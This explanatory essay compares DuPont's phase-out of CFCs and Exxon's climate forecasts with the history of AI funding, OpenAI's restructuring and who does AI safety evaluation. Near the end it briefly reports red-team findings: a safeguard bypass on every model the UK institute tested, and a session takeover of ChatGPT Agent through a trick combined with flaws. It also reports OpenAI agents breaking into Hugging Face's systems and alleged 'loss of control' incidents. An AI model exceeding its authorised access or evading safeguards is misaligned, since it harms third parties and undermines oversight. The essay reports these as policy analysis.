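DuPont said it had followed the science. Its 1988 decision fits this claim well, because the company reversed its position as soon as the panel reported, as it had promised in the 1970s. The science explains less well why DuPont began to support limits in 1986, about a year before anyone had measured the link between chlorine and the hole. Its scientists relied on models similar to ones already published in 1985.

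The threat of regulation had changed more. In 1986, Steed and the director of the Alliance believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. After what happened with aerosols, DuPont had good reason to prefer a treaty that applied to everyone.

Maxwell and Briscoe put most weight on profit. The two main CFCs had become cheap bulk chemicals that earned DuPont little. The substitutes were hard to make, so only a few large companies would be able to sell them, and their price was expected to be five to ten times as high. Manufacturers that used CFCs could afford the higher price because CFCs made up so little of their products' cost. If a $500 refrigerator contains $1 worth of CFCs, even a tenfold increase adds only $9 to its price.

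But DuPont could not earn this profit without regulation. Heckert later wrote that substitutes "could never hope to compete" while CFCs were available, because customers would buy the cheaper product. The profit from substitutes therefore can't fully replace the threat of regulation as an explanation.

The timing of DuPont's research on substitutes for CFCs suggests that the prospect of regulation drove it. By the late 1970s the company's chemists had identified several possible replacements, although all were too toxic or too expensive. In the early 1980s, when new federal limits looked unlikely, DuPont stopped funding the work. By 1986, when limits looked likely again, it had moved decisively back towards substitutes. The industry then conceded that it could have them ready within five years, about as long as the research had been neglected. If DuPont had carried on, the world might have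 given up CFCs several years sooner.

This pattern suggests that DuPont invested in alternatives when it expected to need them. The company may also have been responding honestly to the science, because estimates of the damage fell and rose at roughly the same times as the threat of regulation. Someone quoted by Bass Connections, a Duke University project, takes a kinder view and credits DuPont with spending millions of dollars on alternatives while the science was still uncertain.

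Two other explanations look weak. Smith dates the expiry of DuPont's CFC patents to the 1940s, which counts against some people's suggestion that the company wanted to replace CFCs because its patents were running out. Smith also finds that senior management stayed much the same, so new leaders can't explain the change.

The profits were also less certain than the theory implies. Some electronics companies switched to cleaning their circuit boards with water or stopped cleaning them altogether, so they did not need DuPont's replacement. Congress taxed the extra profits that producers made as CFCs became scarce. It also set an end date for some of the substitutes, which still did a little damage to ozone. DuPont's managers were therefore taking a risk, but they could not have foreseen all this in 1986, so profit may still have been important to them. Expected regulation seems to be the best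 explanation for the change in 1986, and the new measurements seem to best explain the speed of the decision in 1988.

The same treaty covers methyl bromide, an ozone-destroying gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil. Many growers said they had no substitute that worked as well at a reasonable price. Industrial countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, but the treaty allowed exemptions for critical uses, and American strawberry growers were still getting them more than ten years later. The binding rule took much longer to work without a substitute that users would accept.

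### Is the ozone layer recovering?

The hole still forms over Antarctica every spring, and its size depends a lot on the weather. It was the fifth smallest since 1992 in 2025, but the seventh largest in 48 years of records in 2026, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season, according to NOAA (2026), the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency. An unusually strong ring of cold winds had enlarged the area where ozone loss could occur. Paul Newman, a University of Maryland scientist who long led NASA's ozone research team, said the hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the air still held as much ozone-destroying gas as in 2000. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) adds that it was not as deep as other large holes.

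The amount of ozone-destroying gas above Antarctica is therefore a better guide to the trend than the ozone hole in any one year. It has fallen by about a third since its peak around 2000, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). In 2022, in one of their four-yearly assessments, the WMO and the UN Environment Programme expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if countries kept their policies in place.

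The summary of the next assessment came out in 2026, and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Scientists now expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover in the 2070s, according to two news reports from late 2026, The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* and Fakti.bg's *The Ozone Hole over Antarctica Reached a Record Size*. That is a few years later than the 2022 estimate, but NOAA still describes the recovery as on track.

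Many of the substitutes for ozone-damaging chemicals were HFCs, which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments amended the treaty to reduce HFCs as well. The WMO expects the amendment to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by the end of the century.

### What Exxon's scientists forecast

Molina and Rowland had to persuade companies of a danger while working outside them. At the oil company Exxon, the company's own scientists told managers in 1977 that burning fossil fuels could warm the planet. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested how accurate the company's forecasts were in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023). They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications by its scientists and found 16 forecasts of global temperature, made between 1977 and 2003. Twelve came from models that the company's scientists had built or run, usually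 with academics, and the other four came from other researchers' work.

They compared each forecast with the warming that followed, up to 2019. A forecast passed if the difference between it and the measured trend was small enough to be explained by statistical uncertainty. A good model can fail this test if people emit more or less carbon dioxide than its users assumed, so the researchers also compared how much warming each forecast gave for a given increase in the heating effect of greenhouse gases. Some forecasts were high and low versions of the same graph, so they counted the results in two ways:

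| Test | Of 16 forecasts | Of 12 separate graphs and tables |
|---|---|---|
| Warming over time | 10 (63%) | 10 (83%) |
| Warming for a given heating effect | 12 (75%) | 9 (75%) |

This is where the published range of 63 to 83% comes from. Forecasts with wide error bars pass more easily, so Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, which is 100% for a perfect forecast and zero for one no better than predicting no warming. The 16 forecasts averaged 67%, so their typical error was about a third of the error from predicting no warming. Independent scientists' forecasts from about the same period averaged 69%. The forecasts in the company's documents averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, and the independent ones averaged 0.19°C.

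In public, however, the company's leaders criticised climate models. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, called the models "not competent" in 2013. An internal memo from 1988 had proposed emphasising the uncertainty of the science.

ExxonMobil, as the company is now called, rejects the charge. Its spokesman, Todd Spitler, said that people who talk about what "Exxon knew" are wrong, and that critics had recast "well-intended, internal policy debates" as a disinformation campaign (Common Dreams). He also said that the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, and that it had published more than 50 peer-reviewed papers (Scientific American). The company did not address the study's specific findings (Michigan Public,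 2023).

The company is right that much of this research was public, since five of the 12 documents with forecasts were scientific papers. It also says its scientists kept pace with others. The study found the same, but that does not explain why the company's chief executives dismissed the models. The researchers are not neutral. Two of them have advised on lawsuits against oil companies, and the Rockefeller Family Fund, a critic of Exxon, helped to pay for the study. This matters less for the forecasts, which anyone can check against the temperature record, than for the researchers' conclusions about the company's motives. Exxon also won a court case in New York in 2019, but the case was about whether it had misled investors over the future costs of climate rules, not whether it had misrepresented the science.

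Exxon understood the danger from oil and gas at least as early and as well as DuPont understood the danger from CFCs, so a difference in knowledge can't explain why DuPont gave up its product and Exxon did not. Giving up its product would have cost Exxon far more. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company had a replacement it hoped would earn more. Oil and gas were most of Exxon's business, it had no substitute that was as profitable, and no binding rule was about to force its competitors to change as well.

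The two cases also differ in scale. Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist at NASA, said in an AFP report carried by The Vibes (2023) that telling ExxonMobil to stop producing fossil fuels would not solve the problem, because people, industries and cities all depend on them. Maxwell and Briscoe warned in 1997 that a climate treaty would be harder to achieve than the Montreal Protocol, because the costs would fall heavily on particular industries while the benefits would be spread thinly over everyone. Later that year governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding limits on greenhouse gases, but the US never ratified it.

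## Who has driven artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) was a research subject for half a century before it became a large business, whereas CFCs and oil were already established businesses when scientists discovered their effects on the atmosphere. The US military paid for much of the early AI research, and universities did most of it. Companies have led since about 2012, and now hardly anyone else can afford to build a *frontier model*, meaning one of the most capable general AI models at a given time.

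### Military money

Artificial intelligence got its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. The organisers wanted to make machines use language and solve problems. The Rockefeller Foundation, which was also paying for Borlaug's wheat research in Mexico, gave $7,500 towards the workshop. It produced no breakthrough, but several attendees later led the first AI laboratories.

According to Leung, ARPA provided most of the American support for AI from the 1960s to the 1990s, mainly through a few universities such as MIT and Stanford. At first it attached almost no conditions. Allen Newell, a leading researcher at Carnegie Mellon, recalled that once the money arrived "we did what we thought was right with it". Military funding therefore affected the pace of early AI, but the researchers chose its direction.

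Governments then became less patient. In 1966 a US advisory committee reported slow progress on machine translation, and the National Research Council stopped paying for it. Three years later Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct military use. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British research council that AI had not met its "grandiose objectives". Britain cut off most funding for AI, and the US also made cuts.

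Funding returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that answer questions in a narrow field by following human-written rules. Sales grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to $2 billion in 1988. In 1983 ARPA, by then called DARPA, announced a ten-year, $1 billion programme to build machines that could see, hear, speak and think like a human. It gave 60% of the money to companies and chose military applications, such as a driverless vehicle for the Army. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which later campaigned against the Clipper chip, objected that AI was least suitable for the uncertain, high-stakes situations the programme was meant for. Expert systems proved less useful than people had hoped, and by the end of the decade DARPA had cut everything without direct military relevance.

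Leung thinks that neither boom would have happened without government money, and that its withdrawal directly caused both slumps. The claim about the slumps is harder to accept, because by the time of each one the research had also run into problems that more money might not have solved. For example, many early programs worked by trial and error, and harder tasks needed far more computing power than anyone had.

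### Neural networks before companies wanted them

Today's AI comes from a different approach, in which nobody has to write the rules. A neural network contains many adjustable values, and a computer changes them little by little until the network gives the right answers to a set of examples. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues popularised an efficient way to make these adjustments. Three years later Yann LeCun, at AT&T's Bell Labs, used it to read handwritten postcodes.

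Bell Labs was an exception. By the late 1990s most companies and funding agencies had lost interest in neural networks. Hinton had moved to Toronto in 1987, partly because he did not want to depend on American military money. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that gets much of its income from Canadian governments, supported him there. In 2004 it began funding a small programme, led by Hinton, that brought together LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers who still believed in neural networks.

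In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. They had trained their network on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that Nvidia designed for video games. Within months, Google bought their new company for $44 million.

CIFAR's programme met the same conditions as the successful foundation grants for rice and nuclear security. It's hard to say how much difference it made. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio were stubborn and had other support, and the 2012 result also needed cheap chips and a huge collection of labelled photographs, which university researchers had assembled. But CIFAR was one of the few funders that chose to support this research before it was profitable.

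### Why only companies could pay

Researchers soon found that larger networks, trained on more examples, did better in a fairly predictable way, which was a reason to build bigger ones. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the computing used to train notable models has doubled roughly every five months, or grown about fivefold a year. Costs have risen more slowly because chips have become cheaper for the work they do. Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the largest models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

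At that rate, a project that costs $1 million in one year costs $2.4 million the next and about $80 million after five years. No university's grants grow that fast, but a company's budget can if customers pay to use the model or investors expect that they will, and the income from one model helps pay for the next.

AI researchers have increasingly gone to companies, where more money is available. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) reports that about 70% of new PhDs in AI now go to companies, up from about 20% two decades ago. It also reports that in 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence AI research in universities, and that Google spent as much on a single laboratory, DeepMind.

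### How far ahead companies are

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, or 91.6%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Universities produced one on their own and another five with companies. In 2024 the companies' share was nearly 90%, and no notable model came from a university alone. Epoch AI picks these models by hand, for reasons such as record-breaking results or many citations, so the figures don't cover every model. This method probably favours large models, which companies are best placed to build, but only a very large bias would make it miss a strong public-sector rival.

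The four largest spenders, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. That is over four times the roughly $171 billion the US federal government spent on all research and development in 2023. The comparison is rough because much of the companies' money pays for data centres that serve customers, and some of it is unrelated to AI.

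Public computing programmes are tiny by comparison. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives American researchers access to computers, supported about 900 teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run it. Britain's largest public machine for AI, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has about 5,400 chips. Stanford HAI estimates the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million similar chips, so Isambard-AI has about 0.03% of it.

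Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also reports a median of four GPUs in papers at eight leading conferences.

Universities still publish most of the research. Hao and colleagues counted 4,851 university papers on large general-purpose models from 2022 to 2024, compared with 1,425 from companies. Only about 15% of all the papers named their type of funder, and 85.5% of those had government money. Much of this research studies or adapts models that companies built, so the number of papers alone doesn't show that AI is still mainly a public, academic enterprise.

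Companies also influence the direction of research they do jointly with academics. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) studied about 9,000 papers and their accompanying code. Purely academic work was still the most common kind, but teams that mixed academics with company researchers chose questions closer to those that companies work on, and their papers and code attracted more attention. The extra attention may be partly because companies choose to work with the strongest academics.

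### OpenAI's change of structure

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is the best test of whether a non-profit can remain a leading AI developer. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects, for the benefit of humanity. They announced $1 billion in pledges, but by OpenAI's account donors gave only about $130 million. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns, while the non-profit's board kept control. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and much more later.

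OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it could not run the company without its staff or Microsoft, an investor that was ready to hire them.

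OpenAI then wanted a structure that investors would find more normal. Half of a planned $40 billion investment from the Japanese firm SoftBank depended on the change. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) states that the first proposal would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it is based, objected. They had power over the plan because they supervise charities, not because of any law about AI.

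The company completed a compromise on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is a public benefit corporation, which has to pursue a stated mission and consider other people's interests as well as its shareholders'. These are the main terms:

- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- It holds shares worth about $130 billion at the time, roughly a quarter of the company, and will get more if the company reaches a valuation target, according to Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*. Taylor chairs OpenAI's board.
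- Microsoft owns about 27%, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025).
- Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030, or until AGI is verified if that happens sooner. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud computing, as Fortune (2025) reported.
- A safety committee of the Foundation's board can stop the release of a product. Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors must not also sit on the company's board, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

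Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said she wanted safety to come before profit and the non-profit to keep control and be treated fairly, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. Robert Weissman, of the campaign group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the non-profit's control "is illusory", because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman looks like an attempt to do so, but it failed, which mostly supports Weissman's point. Nearly the same people can also run both organisations, because only two directors have to be separate.

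The Foundation has pledged $25 billion to health and AI safety, which would make it one of the largest funders of either. But most of its wealth is in shares of a company it may need to restrain. The Rockefeller Foundation did not have this conflict of interest when it preserved traditional crops.

OpenAI stayed at the frontier only by raising money as a company does. The Allen Institute for AI, which is still a conventional non-profit, contributed to one notable model in 2025. Stanford HAI reports that another of the institute's models matched xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer adjustable values, mainly because the institute had chosen its training data carefully. A non-profit can therefore do impressive work cheaply, although matching an existing model on some tests is easier than building the best one.

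### Surveys of general-AI projects

In 2017 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank, published the first survey of projects trying to build AGI. It found 45. The institute's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* found 72, but it also raised the count for 2017 to 70, so most of the apparent growth came from better searching.

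Governments and non-profits played minor roles, and the institute found no large government or military project. Academic projects mostly aimed to advance knowledge and did not work on safety, nor did most of the small companies. The projects that worked on safety were mainly corporate ones whose stated aim was to benefit humanity. These findings cover only people trying to build AGI, so they leave out academics who studied AI safety without building anything.

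GCRI suggested that governments might matter mainly as regulators. So far that looks largely right about who builds the technology, but the number of projects is now a poor measure of influence. Even in 2020 the largest project had over 100 times as many people as the smallest. Since then a few companies have pulled far ahead, and AGI, once an unusual ambition, has become the stated goal of some of the world's richest companies. Governments also now do more than regulate, because they buy AI for their armed forces and restrict who can buy the chips.

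### Four predictions from 2019

Leung used her life-cycle model to predict what would happen to AI after 2019. She expected the US government to turn to export controls and to press companies to serve national defence. She also expected laws to tighten and researchers to lose influence. She kept these forecasts deliberately cautious and assumed that AI would follow the pattern of earlier technologies.

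She was right about export controls, although they took a different form. In 2018, when the government was considering limits on a long list of AI technologies, much of it software, she warned that these might work no better than the controls on encryption. In October 2022 the government instead restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Chips are much easier to control than software, because nobody can copy them over the internet, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the leading ones.

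The US government has since both tightened and loosened the controls. The Biden administration strengthened them in 2023, and in January 2025 it issued a rule that would have limited chip sales to most of the world and also covered some trained models. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May, and by the end of the year it had agreed to let Nvidia sell some restricted chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. Companies wanted to make these sales, as they had wanted to export encryption products in the 1990s.

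It is also unclear how much the controls have achieved. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percentage points on one measure, according to Quartz. The gap might have been even smaller without the controls, or Chinese companies might have learned to do more with fewer chips because of them.

Leung's prediction about defence was mostly right, but partly for the wrong reasons. In 2018 Google employees discovered that the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage in a programme called Project Maven. More than 4,000 signed a letter of protest, about a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Leung expected that companies that depended on public goodwill might refuse such work, while less visible ones would take it. The start-up Anduril did join Maven.

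By 2025 the famous companies had changed their minds about military work. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. That July the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Leung attributes Apple's resistance to the FBI, when telephone carriers cooperated, to its dependence on ordinary customers. The AI companies also depended on ordinary customers but took military work, which counts against that explanation.

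A dispute followed when Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, which could also cost it business with defence contractors. Anthropic sued, and the first rulings were mixed. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time.

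This was stronger pressure than she had described. The government was also in a different position from 1962, when it bought nearly all microchips. A $200 million contract is small for these companies, so the government could not rely on its orders alone and threatened Anthropic's other business instead.

The forecast that researchers would lose influence is harder to judge. Leung thought Google's retreat from Maven might be an anomaly, since Amazon and Microsoft had both kept government contracts that their employees opposed. In 2026 hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits, but it did not prevent OpenAI's agreement. Yet the staff who brought Altman back in 2023 had more power than any group of researchers in her three historical cases. They used it to support their company's leadership, and many of them owned shares that could have lost value.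 Researchers at frontier companies seem to have much more influence when they want what investors want.

University researchers have lost ground. They lack chips, and the share of proposals that the National Science Foundation funds fell from 26% to 19% in the 2025 fiscal year. She also expected governments to limit the movement of AI researchers. The number moving to the US has dropped by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI, but this figure doesn't separate the effect of American rules from that of better opportunities elsewhere.

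The prediction about law was right for Europe, which passed a general AI law in 2024, and for some American states, but less accurate for the US federal government. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), the published version of Chesterman's essay, points out that one of Trump's first acts in his second term was to withdraw his predecessor's executive order on AI. Chesterman argues that power is moving from governments to companies, and that most governments outside Europe hesitate to regulate because they fear losing business. Leung expected governments to regain control as a technology matured. The treatment of Anthropic fits her view better, since a weak government could not threaten a large company in this way. But the government used that power to remove a limit on military use of AI.

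### Should a government build it?

Some people want the state to go further and build advanced AI itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would take charge of an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He supported this because he thought companies could not protect their work from Chinese spies and should not control something so powerful. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

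In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis suggested that a single international body should develop advanced AI while everyone else stopped developing it. Without competitors, the body could take as long as it needed to make each system safe.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang object in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would notice an American project and might sabotage it or start its own. In 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weighed merging Western efforts into one project and came out against it. They worried most that whoever ran the only project would have too much power, whereas competing companies limit one another. They also doubted that a merger would reliably slow the race with China.

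Much of this disagreement depends on whether a government with no domestic competitors would use the extra time for safety. The records of the Manhattan Project and the Atomic Energy Commission are discouraging. An international body might behave better, but the Baruch Plan to create one for nuclear technology failed.

A government that wanted its own AI project would also face practical obstacles. Unlike DuPont in 1942, AI companies want to keep the business, and they already own the data centres and employ the specialists. A government could take them over by law or pay them to work on its project, but if it started from nothing, it would have to match private spending of hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

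China's government has so far steered AI companies instead of replacing them. It published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and chose companies to help carry it out. Quartz reports that Chinese government investment funds have put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies since 2000. Alibaba, a private company, released 11 of China's 30 notable models in 2025.

The closest American equivalent is the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to use AI in scientific research. The order that created it in November 2025 compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Allen and Taufer report that in March 2026 the programme offered researchers $293 million, about 0.04% of what the four largest companies planned to spend on buildings and equipment that year.

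## Who does AI safety work

A non-profit was studying the dangers of advanced AI before DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Universities, companies and governments have since taken up the subject. But only a few companies can afford to build frontier models, so anyone else who wants to examine the newest ones needs a company's permission.

### How the work spread

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI, the non-profit for which Grace studied Szilard. At first it tried to speed up AGI development. Campos and Schiff write that it changed course in 2005, after its staff realised that a machine far more capable than people could do enormous harm. In the same year the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Most people at both places had no background in technical AI research, and critics doubted that their ideas would apply to real systems.

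MIRI, one of the first organisations to work on the dangers of AGI, also helped to start DeepMind, the first company that set out to build it. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, MIRI's main donor, who became the company's first investor.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wider audience in 2014. In 2016 Stuart Russell opened a research centre for AI safety at Berkeley, and researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described dangers that people could study in ordinary AI systems. DeepMind and OpenAI formed safety teams at about the same time. In 2021 former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI to do what its developers intend), left to start a non-profit. Its evaluation team became a separate non-profit, METR (Model Evaluation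 and Threat Research), in 2023.

Governments were the last to take up AI safety work. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and the US soon had a similar body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By then the two oldest groups were doing less technical research. Oxford closed Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned mainly to public campaigning.

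### People, money and papers

By a rough count, the equivalent of 1,100 full-time staff worked on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of them did technical research. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a much lower figure from a documentary, which claims that fewer than 200 people focus on AI safety and more than 20,000 work on AGI. The documentary must be using a narrower definition or an old number. Any such count depends on whether stopping a chatbot from giving dangerous advice is classed as safety work or ordinary product development.

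Papers are easier to count. For *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by the three leading machine-learning conferences. It classed 2,328 of them as safety research. These are the results for selected years:

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3 |
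| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1 |
| 2026 (two of the three conferences) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3 |

This definition covers the risks of frontier models and of AI that works against its developers' intentions. It leaves out fairness, false statements and general reliability, which were counted in other categories. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University used a broader definition in 2024 and estimated that safety made up about 2% of all AI research from 2017 to 2022. At the three conferences, safety research under the narrower definition never exceeded 1% in those years. The two counts also cover different sets of papers, so the difference in definitions may not explain the whole gap.

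Most of the recent growth in AI safety papers came from researchers outside the specialist organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety group, company laboratory or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with readable text had one. Most of the others probably came from universities, although the study did not classify them that way.

The companies' share of safety papers depends on how one credits joint work. MATS, a fellowship programme for new researchers, led 48 papers, Mila, an institute in Montreal, led 46, and Google DeepMind led 42. But DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51, more than any outside group. The study also credited Mila with leading a paper more readily than it credited companies. It missed the reports and blog posts in which companies and non-profits publish a lot of their safety work.

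The funding figures are less complete. In 2025 the UK institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The funder Coefficient Giving offered about $40 million for technical safety research that year. It appears 120 times in the conference papers' acknowledgements, while the next most common charitable funder appears ten times. METR, a small non-profit, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

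According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, over twice the UK institute's budget. But the companies decide what counts as safety, and some of the money may pay for things their customers would have demanded anyway.

### What each kind of organisation has and lacks

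Company researchers can study a model while it is still in training, and they have the computers to test their ideas on it. Early access matters because a company may use a model internally for months before anyone else knows it exists. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 and had not released them. But these researchers usually need permission to publish, and they are judging the organisation that pays them.

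University researchers can publish what they like, but they have few chips and mostly work on models that companies have already released. Those models are enough for many subjects. The largest group of conference papers, 657, is about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Researchers can do a lot of this work on smaller models that anyone can download. Only 55 papers test for dangerous capabilities, which are most worrying in the newest models.

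Non-profits such as METR specialise in safety tests of AI models, and they have slowly gained more access. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had tried out informal evaluations with Anthropic and OpenAI but had no formal right to test their models. By October 2025 Anthropic was giving METR an unredacted risk report, an internal review of it and interviews with staff. Even so, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time.

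METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but it does accept access to models and free use of them from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. An evaluator in this position doesn't lose income by publishing unfavorable results, but it could lose its access.

Government institutes have knowledge that others lack, especially about weapons. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, the US institute, got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that can use websites on a person's behalf. CAISI found two security flaws that at first looked harmless. Its staff combined them with a way of tricking the AI and could then take over a user's session about half the time. The UK institute worked with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 frontier models and found a way past the safeguards of every system it attacked, though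 it reported that this was taking longer, in one case hours instead of minutes.

Neither institute can stop a company from releasing a model, and both rely on voluntary agreements for early access. Other parts of government have legal powers. The EU's AI law lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model. However, Charnock and colleagues point out that the accompanying code asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the term. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents of "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court can order a company to hand over documents, but usually long after the event.

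Even with better access, poor tests would still limit safety evaluations. Alex Mallen, of the non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very hard to learn much about how a model will behave outside the specific settings where it was tested. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel said that tests become less accurate as AI systems get more complex, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

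### Who investigated the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI investigated and published a report. It also gave access to two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who published their own report in August.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside investigators initially had two days at OpenAI's offices and that the company invited them back twice, for six days in total. There was far more material than they could read in that time, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered "significantly worse" than a human researcher's. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Mother Jones' publisher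 is suing OpenAI over copyright, but these criticisms come from the investigators themselves.

Readers had less reason to suspect the outsiders of protecting OpenAI than to suspect the company's own staff. The outsiders also knew what they wanted to see, since METR had published a list before the end of July of the questions such an investigation should answer and the access it might need. But they could stay only as long as OpenAI allowed, whereas federal investigators have a legal right to the wreckage and the airline's records after an American plane crash.

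### What became of the September pledges

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". In the talks that followed, both companies asked for significant control over what the evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic later became more flexible.

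Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR had started work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is too favourable to Anthropic, because a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

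A month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo published the most detail about its terms, which were stricter than METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Talking to staff | Staff can speak to METR much as they would to a colleague who works on risk | Staff need OpenAI's approval before any substantive conversation |
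| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture | Information it considers a security risk, a trade secret or technically infeasible to share |
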